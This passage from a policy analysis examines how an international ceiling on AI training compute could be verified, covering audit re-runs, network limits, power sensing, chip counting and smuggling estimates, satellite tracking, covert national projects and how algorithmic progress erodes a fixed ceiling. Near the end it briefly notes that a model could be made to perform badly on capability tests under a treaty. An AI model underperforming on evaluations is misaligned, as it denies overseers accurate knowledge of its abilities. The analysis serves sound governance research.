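Cankaya proposes that the owner record everything that affects the rounding. During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the owner can log it as a single number. His software has exactly reproduced the results of a small model, Qwen3 4B, though he has not yet optimised the software for speed. Other developers have made their training calculations repeatable with little loss, which the AI company Thinking Machines puts at about 5%. Repeatability looks like a solvable engineering problem, but no one will know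 the false-alarm rate at a frontier data centre until someone runs the test at that scale.

Some mismatches would remain, and inspectors could not tell from a mismatch alone whether a cosmic ray had flipped a bit, the audit software had made an error, or the owner had cheated. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as a violation, but owners could cheat safely if every mismatch were excused as a malfunction. Inspectors could tolerate a fixed rate of mismatches, but an owner who knew the rate could cheat within it. At New Carlisle, a tolerance of 0.1% would cover 2 × 10^24 FLOP every 90 days, twice MIRI's ceiling. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, which could be followed by more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

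### Limiting the flow of data

Another approach makes large training runs impractical at sites declared as inference-only. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to its parameters, whereas serving a finished model involves sending out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside. A single pod of 128 H100s would take about 225 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

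Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without seeing any code, so the method reveals very little. It uses existing equipment, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in less than a year. The main drawback is that the limits would hinder permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video. The limits would not work at sites where the ceiling still allowed training.

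Plan A includes a version of this idea. It would remove the network that carries gradients between racks of chips and leave only the one that carries requests and answers. People who have examined the scheme think the remaining network would need a limit too, because it is also fast. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, sending the gradients of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours, and ordinary training sends them after every step.

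Some training methods require much less communication. Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections, with updates compressed 146-fold and exchanged only once every 30 steps. If the same approach worked for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, each five minutes of calculation would require about 46 minutes of sending data. Training would be about ten times slower, but a large site could still train fast enough to matter. However, Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, while a frontier data centre would need thousands, so the real slowdown could be much greater. Some of these checks also rely on distinguishing training from inference, which is harder with reinforcement learning because it consists largely of inference.

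Other questions about Plan A remain open. Periodically wiping the chips' memory would stop a rack from accumulating the results of secret training, but in an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a wipe took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A defender of the plan proposes keeping disks out of the racks, which might cut the time to under an hour.

Re-running work can confirm that a certain program produced a certain output, but someone still has to decide whether the program was training a model. Plan A would allow only approved programs and models at inference sites. A newer proposal would limit the data and compute needed to reproduce any one output, on the theory that a large training run would exceed those limits by a factor of about a million.

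The computers that re-run the work could leak information. If shielding limited a hidden channel to 1,000 bits per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model through it would take about 250 years, but stealing a one-page description of a new training method would take about 20 seconds. Shielding therefore protects a model's parameters much better than it protects a short idea that would help a rival train more efficiently. For this reason, Cankaya wants much stricter isolation for the audit room than for the rest of the data centre.

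### Measuring power and using the chips' own reports

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing what the chips could have done with what the owner declared. Sensors outside the chips record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If declared jobs run suspiciously slowly, or the chips use more power than those jobs need, the owner may have used some of the capacity for undeclared work. The readings reveal little sensitive information, but the owner would have to make sure that the sensors contained no hidden spying equipment. Suitable sensors may already exist, but the methods for interpreting their readings still have unsolved problems.

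The compute declared for a training run will never exactly match the operations the chips perform. Developers often repeat some operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may take 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the owner could use the difference of 5 × 10^24 as cover for undeclared work. This margin matters little under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but it is five times MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

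Reports from the chips themselves would be far more precise. Secure boot, which many chips already have, allows only approved system software to run. With further development, each chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

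If these features were secure, they would reveal almost nothing beyond the certificate, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and next-generation chips are secure. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own comparable technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

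A middle option is to put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both governments would still have to trust the processor.

### Asking the people who work there

Large training projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Inspectors could interview employees regularly and offer them rewards, anonymity and a safe way to report violations. This could detect anything that enough employees know about, including an attempt to defeat the technical devices. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would reveal fewer secrets. Interviews and whistleblower programmes already exist in other fields, and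 Baker and colleagues consider them the easiest layers of verification to set up at short notice.

Nobody knows how well interviews would work. A government could limit knowledge of a secret training run to a small, carefully chosen group and threaten anyone who talked. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about such a run. Interviews are therefore most useful in the first months of an agreement, while the parties are still installing better verification equipment.

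### How long the technology would take

| Method | State of development | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and registers | Uses existing means | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Uses existing means | Less than 2 years |
| Limits on data flows | Existing equipment, not proven against a state | Less than 1 year |
| Power readings matched to approved jobs | Early experiments | Less than 2 years |
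| Re-running a sample | Software prototypes | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors and tamper-proof boxes | Early research | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from late 2024 and assume that someone does the work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a similar range under deliberately pessimistic conditions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

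They report that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances, and that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides have checked. Some other rules, especially detailed ones for AI in weapons, face political and technical barriers that may prevent agreement. They add that research and policy decisions made now can lower the cost of verification later.

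The Oxford report's summary rates rules for data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that states need very soon, but they assume strong political will and are prepared to rely on inspectors' access in place of technology. If governments refuse to give foreign inspectors access to their code, the Oxford timetable is the better guide. Five years of work starting at the end of 2026 would finish a year after the deadline for a verified ceiling, although the report also mentions "a few years", which could fit. The studies are not independent of one another, since Scher and Miles Brundage, a co-author of the RAND paper, both contributed to the Oxford report.

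Funding for this work has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors and related devices, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a broader group of hardware methods. The total is at most about $14 million, while renting the chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. In early 2025, most of the specific problems Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no work.

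Laboratory demonstrations would settle more than further papers. The most useful would re-run random pieces of a real frontier training run on independently built computers and count the mismatches, which would replace the assumed false-alarm rate with a measured one. Another would give a skilled team full control of a monitored cluster and test whether it could train a model and get it out undetected. Engineers also need to train a large model on thousands of racks with severely restricted connections, to measure how much the restrictions slow training. Amodo Design is already testing whether simple fibre splitters work at the link speeds used inside AI clusters, which will determine whether inspectors can tap training traffic cheaply.

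Baker and colleagues would start with pilot projects, then move to test attacks by the best available experts, and then to mass production. Production alone could be a large task, because the most precise versions need a tap or sensor for every chip, or millions of devices in total.

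## Technical studies: finding chips that were never declared

Network taps and re-runs work only in buildings that a state has declared. A state that wanted to exceed the ceiling could leave some chips undeclared and train with those. Inspectors would need an independent count of the chips each side had when the agreement began, which would be the hardest number in the agreement to establish.

The world has so many AI chips that a small error in counting them could hide a large training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A count that was 99% complete would miss 171,000, slightly more than a 90-day run of Grok 4's size needs. A 90-day run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs only 320, so to rule one out, the count could miss no more than about one chip in 50,000.

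### How many chips each country has

Most of the world's AI chips should be easy to find. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They publish accounts and build sites too large to overlook. But inspectors would have to look beyond the well-known AI developers, because Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to other users.

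Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This estimate relies on customs records. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11%, measured by the power the chips draw. An older Epoch AI count, limited to known clusters, gave China 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

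ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes China's total compute as an unanswered question and approaches it in two ways. It adds up every chip that China could have obtained, and it works out how much compute Chinese companies must have needed to train and run their models. Treaty inspectors could compare the same two figures, although a state could hide both the chips and a training run.

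Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million more, so China's total could have been between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. That gap of 1.3 million is about eight times the number needed to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days.

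Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. In the first, it added up the publicly alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for undetected smuggling. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the diversions it lists. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company, but explicitly state only that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, press reports suggest that tens of thousands of chips are missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The adjustment is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

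The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales. Its median estimate is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst was 452,000. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's second method both build on a study of smuggling in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

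The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips that the US government does not. It could declare them when an agreement began, and might be more willing to if the United States promised not to punish the buyers. American officials would still struggle to tell whether it had declared them all.

Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. These chips belong in the host country's inventory. An agreement between only the United States and China would give inspectors no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, for example. It would have to either forbid developers from training at uninspected sites abroad or include the countries that host those sites.

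China's own production is small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summary puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and says the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But if Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would still be 400,000, enough for two training runs of Grok 4's size at once.

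Legal imports could change the Chinese total faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Legal imports depend on American policy, including the November 2026 export rule, and on China's own import restrictions.

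### Why future chips are easier to count

Every advanced AI chip passes through a few factories before it reaches a customer. TSMC's factories rely on ASML's lithography machines, which depend on mirrors from the German optics company Zeiss. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for printing the circuits. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and mount beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

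Memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese producers expand. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Inspectors can also check the number of chips a factory reports against its memory deliveries, because each type of AI chip uses a known amount of memory.

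Plan A would use these bottlenecks directly. Chip designers and factories would ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the shipments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its author, who contributed to the scenario, calls this part easy because all the relevant companies are in the United States, China or states closely tied to them.

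Chips already sold are much harder to trace. Many have passed through several owners, and some through China's grey market, where reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. One dealer said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, an order of 300 would be almost enough for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP.

Chips sold before tracking began will make up a shrinking share of the total. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grew at that rate, the untracked chips would make up about a sixth of it after two years. This helps if the aim is to keep a secret project far behind the declared ones, but much less if the aim is to enforce a fixed ceiling, because 160,000 hidden chips can do the same training run until they wear out, however many other chips exist.

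### Following sales and watching from above

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. But investigators would need both approaches for chips that have already left the factory.

Sales records are a good starting point. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The allegations against Megaspeed rest on a similar comparison. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors under an agreement would make the same comparison for every large buyer.

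C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used public documents to trace at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, to Chinese universities and research institutions. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes permit documents in which developers named the banned chips they meant to install. But these buyers had little reason to hide from their own government, and selling such chips is not illegal in China. A government concealing a forbidden training run would not issue public permits for it, so these searches would probably work less well against a secret state project.

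Analysts can use satellite images to find large sites and see when they start up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because blurred colours over its cooling towers showed that fans were turning. They later looked for water vapour and parked cars at other buildings. By August 2026 they estimated that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplied 170 megawatts to its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

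The images are better evidence of power than of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, needs only about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent because its chips are more efficient. If the Horinger buildings secretly held chips like those, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Analysts inferred which chips were inside partly from company disclosures, which they would not have for a site that a state was hiding.

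Horinger was also easy to find, since officials held a ceremony when construction began. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as an independent check where public information is incomplete, but they are still far from providing a full count. In November 2025, the public map that now includes Horinger covered only about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, and its makers warned that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. National intelligence services have better satellites, and they can also intercept communications and recruit people who have worked at a site. A defector could identify a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse, though governments can't plan on anyone defecting.

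### Why a low ceiling is harder to police

The power needed by a hidden run depends on how large a run the ceiling forbids. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring that to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by the number of chips gives:

| Hidden run (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Power | Power if the run takes 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
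| 10^24, MIRI's ceiling | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.11 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1.1 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 11 MW |
| 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's | 160,000 | 224 MW | 56 MW |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates 300 megawatts with the consumption of 250,000 households. At that rate, the largest run, at 224 megawatts, would use as much power as almost 190,000 households, and the smallest, at about half a megawatt, as much as about 370. A new load as big as the largest run's requires grid connections or a power station, along with cooling equipment that satellites can see, while the smallest run's load could belong to any factory or hospital.

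MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site would use about 14 megawatts and could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is thirty times MIRI's proposed ceiling but a sixteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. With the detection abilities MIRI assumes, states could therefore police a ceiling near the 2026 frontier much more confidently than the one MIRI proposes.

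A patient cheat can reduce the power further, as the last column shows. More efficient chips also reduce it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continued for four years, the 224 megawatts would fall to about 70. Power is a useful signal today, but each year inspectors would have to lower the level at which they investigate a site.

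A state could also spread the work over many small sites. A training run of Grok 4's size split among 100 sites would need 1,600 chips and a little over 2 megawatts at each. This would slow the training and require staff, equipment and a cover story at every site. If each site independently had a 3% chance of discovery, investigators would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97^100). Real discoveries would not be independent, and investigators who found a small site might not recognize it as part of a larger operation.

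This kind of policing would eventually fail as dangerous models came to need less hardware to train. Astral Codex Ten argues that once a university department has enough hardware to train one, rivals cannot make a deal without trusting each other, because either could hide a few scattered machines.

### Making chips report where they are

Inspectors could avoid some of this searching if chips could prove their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers at known places send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The reply reveals only an approximate location, and no inspector has to enter the building.

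The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device at the approved location and move the chip elsewhere. A state has the resources to attempt this, so Scher and Thiergart say the method probably needs better chip security first. Existing chips might also need a second processor to sign the replies. If a chip never replied, inspectors would know only that something was wrong and would still have to find the chip.

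So far, location rules have been part of export control. A congressional committee has recommended passing the Chip Security Act, which is meant to make exported American AI chips report their location. Even if the bill worked perfectly, it would give China no information about chips in the United States and would not cover Huawei's chips. A ceiling would need the American and Chinese governments to accept the same rule for all their chips, including those at home. Location checks also show only where a chip is, so finding out what it was doing would still require the methods for checking declared data centres.

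### Plan A's estimate of a hidden national project

AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of what a determined state could hide. Its supplement on covert projects assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Under those assumptions, it estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal (an 80% interval) without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten's figure that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips leaves 1.5% untraced, roughly the top of that range. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

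Recent experience suggests the estimate may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval of about 1% to 7%. The comparison is imperfect, because those chips arrived over several years and China could choose to declare them. Still, Plan A assumes much better enforcement than the United States achieved in 2024 and 2025.

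The delay is the more important part of the model. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development. The group's median estimate for the hidden project was 1.5 million before allowing for detection, and in the branch of the scenario that follows such a project, the project has about 500,000. The group calculates that the project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

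One reader doubted that a hidden project would take over ten years to do one year's work, since the pause would begin about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. One of Plan A's authors replied that compute drives progress and that the project would have very little of it. With 500,000 chips against 100 million, it would have about a two-hundredth of the research compute. If progress were proportional to compute, a year's work would take two centuries. A delay of just over a decade therefore assumes that having less compute slows research much less than proportionally, or that the project learns a great deal from others. The length of the delay depends heavily on the size of these effects, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale.

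The odds of detection are even less certain. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, but that confidence is part of the story and isn't evidence that detection would work. One participant in the discussion personally put the chance that espionage would expose a secret project at over 70%, in a world where states had dismantled the chip industry. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, and it lists the subject as a priority for further research. No state has ever tried to hide AI chips from treaty inspectors, so such a model can't be calibrated against past cases. It can show which assumptions matter most, such as how early the diversion begins and how much published research helps the cheater, but its percentages are informed guesses.

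Even if the estimates are right, they are less reassuring for a fixed ceiling than for Plan A, which tolerates a hidden project because declared projects keep growing and stay far ahead. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times Grok 4's training compute. A hidden project of the size in Plan A's scenario could therefore exceed any ceiling set near the largest known run of 2026. One of Plan A's authors made a similar point about stricter plans, saying that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage while everyone else had millions, but might bring a large one in a world that had given up most of its computing power.

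## Trend measurements: how fast a fixed ceiling loses its effect

Even if inspectors accounted for every chip, a fixed ceiling in FLOP would limit capability less each year, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute. Aaron Scher of MIRI gives an example in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost eight times MIRI's proposed ceiling. About seven and a half months later, its developer released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which performed better with a tenth of the training compute and would have fitted under the ceiling.

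The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer training at a fixed ceiling could reach a capability that would have required g^t times as much compute when the ceiling was set. Published estimates of g differ so widely that they lead to quite different conclusions about how long a ceiling would stay effective.

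### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. It compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The estimate excludes post-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it is best treated as a historical rate.

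Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). A small error in k therefore changes the result greatly, and k was estimated from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama series. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a main result of a 6-fold fall per year, with a range from 2 to 50 depending on the model family.

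Scher measured this more directly. For each level of capability on a widely used index, he found the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, then calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. These rates apply to matching a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Some of the trend lines rest on very few models, and the rates for individual levels range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000 a year.

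Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that such a wide spread meant the method was unreliable. He also suspected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 were inflating the result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catching up, but he still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

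Two other estimates are lower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), obtained about 3.5 times a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure that includes post-training. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pooled four estimates to get about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His figure is only indirect evidence about training, because he was mainly interested in the cost of running models and gave most weight to a fall in inference prices.

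Anson Ho, who led both Ho studies, now guesses that the rate is a factor of 10 a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That interval fairly reflects what is known. A negotiator could reasonably plan for a factor of 6 to 10 a year, but the agreement would have to work even if the true rate were well outside that range.

### What 10^24 FLOP would be worth after four years

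Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes effect and stays fixed. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to achieve what 10^24 FLOP can achieve four years later. The last column shows how long it would take for 10^24 FLOP to achieve what a run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, could achieve at the start.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Worth of 10^24 FLOP after four years | Time to match 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
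|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 × 10^25 (81 times as much) | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | Combined benchmark scale | 1.3 × 10^27 (about 1,300 times) | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | Ho's guess, including post-training | 10^28 (10,000 times) | 2.7 years |
| 16 times | Catching up, median | 6.6 × 10^28 (about 65,000 times) | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 1.3 × 10^31 (13 million times) | 1.5 years |

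The last two rows probably exaggerate the four-year effect. Catching up is fast partly because developers can learn from stronger models and copy their outputs. Once models under the ceiling matched the best ones from before the agreement, developers would have no stronger models to learn from, and progress would slow to the rate at the frontier. The catch-up rates therefore apply mainly to the first two years or so of a very low ceiling.

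### Whether a ceiling would slow the research

All these rates come from years when developers could run experiments of any size and training runs kept growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect slower progress under a limit. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations since 2012 and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

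Most of the remaining efficiency gains appeared only as models grew. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Developers held to a fixed amount of compute would get no further gains of this kind. A 100-fold gain over 11 years averages about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the compute allowed under a ceiling would be only about five times as effective after four years.

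That is probably too optimistic. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models. The team also did not run its own tests of improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

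A ceiling might also make new methods harder to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if each research team had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations.

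Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at full scale. Those tests matter because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The compute used in Barnett's sample was also growing 2.5 times a year. If that trend continued, the median innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A ceiling at MIRI's level could then slow research noticeably, though less than Barnett's figures suggest, because he considered caps on a team's total compute, whereas a ceiling applies to each run separately. A ceiling near the frontier would leave almost all experiments legal.

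Researchers would adapt as well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts lower returns to software research when compute stops growing, but lists ways around the shortage, such as extrapolating better from small experiments. AI systems that could do the research themselves would be a bigger problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that they could drive rapid progress through inference alone, which a ceiling on training does not limit.

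### Capability from outside the main training run

Developers can also gain capability in ways that a count of pre-training compute does not include. Some of the estimates above already include part of these gains, so adding the full gains to those estimates would count that part twice.

One way to gain capability under a fixed ceiling is to use more compute for inference. A participant in the discussion of Scher's essay noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the index when it reasoned at length and 41 when it did not. No definition of training compute would cover this, because training is already finished. An agreement would need a separate limit on inference or checks on what people use models for. Barnett thinks the existing inspections might be enough if dangerous results required so much inference that only large, monitored clusters could produce them. Scher is less reassured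 and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

Reinforcement learning after the main run is easier to include. A treaty could count every stage of training towards one total, as California's law does, and keep adding to that total when a model changed hands. Otherwise several companies could each add a permitted amount to the same model. But a FLOP used in post-training can raise capability far more than one used in pre-training. A 2023 study that Epoch AI cites found that individual post-training improvements usually helped as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A complete count would therefore close the legal gap but understate the gain in capability. This is one argument for a lower limit on further training of existing models, such as the one in MIRI's draft.

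Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the hardest method to bring under the ceiling by changing how compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and needed about 3% of the training compute. The usual count includes only the smaller model's training. Negotiators could add the compute used to generate the copied text, as the European recital on synthetic data suggests. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion active parameters would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens, a fifth of MIRI's ceiling. Counting this compute would catch large-scale distillation if inspectors could trace where the text came from.

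Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would be stricter, but it would immediately put every student of an existing frontier model over a 10^24 ceiling. It would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer used distillation. Distillation mostly helps a student catch up with its teacher rather than surpass it, so it weakens a ceiling far below existing models much more than one at the frontier.

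### Keeping the ceiling effective

Governments could lower the ceiling every year. A schedule agreed in advance would avoid repeated negotiations, but they would have to guess the rate. To offset four years of progress by a factor of 3 a year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22. At a factor of 16 a year, it would have to fall to 1.5 × 10^19, which one H100 could perform in less than half a day. Each cut would forbid training that had been legal the year before, require inspectors to look for smaller clusters, and impose new losses on governments' own companies, all to keep the same level of safety.

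Periodic review would let the parties use better evidence, and MIRI's draft allows for changes to its thresholds. But every review would also reopen the negotiations. If both states must consent to a change, the one that benefits from the outdated ceiling can refuse. The parties could instead agree that the ceiling falls automatically unless both vote to keep it, but a state that expected to lose from the cuts might never sign.

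A capability test alongside the compute ceiling would detect gains from any source, including distillation and longer reasoning. It could not replace the ceiling, because it can only be run after training. Tests can also miss abilities that a different way of prompting would reveal, and a developer under a treaty would have a reason to make its model perform badly on them. Each government would have to let the other examine its best models, possibly including military ones, and may find that harder to accept than a count of its chips.

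Limits on research would address the cause. Barnett argues that governments would need some to restrain AI for more than a few months. Tadepalli adds that efficiency research may be a better target than research on new capabilities. At the central estimate in his model, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent AI-run research from accelerating itself, though his inputs are too uncertain to rely on that percentage. Such limits would be very difficult politically, because governments would have to restrict scientific work and publication at home and open classified programmes to a rival. They would also need to know what researchers were doing in countries outside the agreement.

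### Choosing the number

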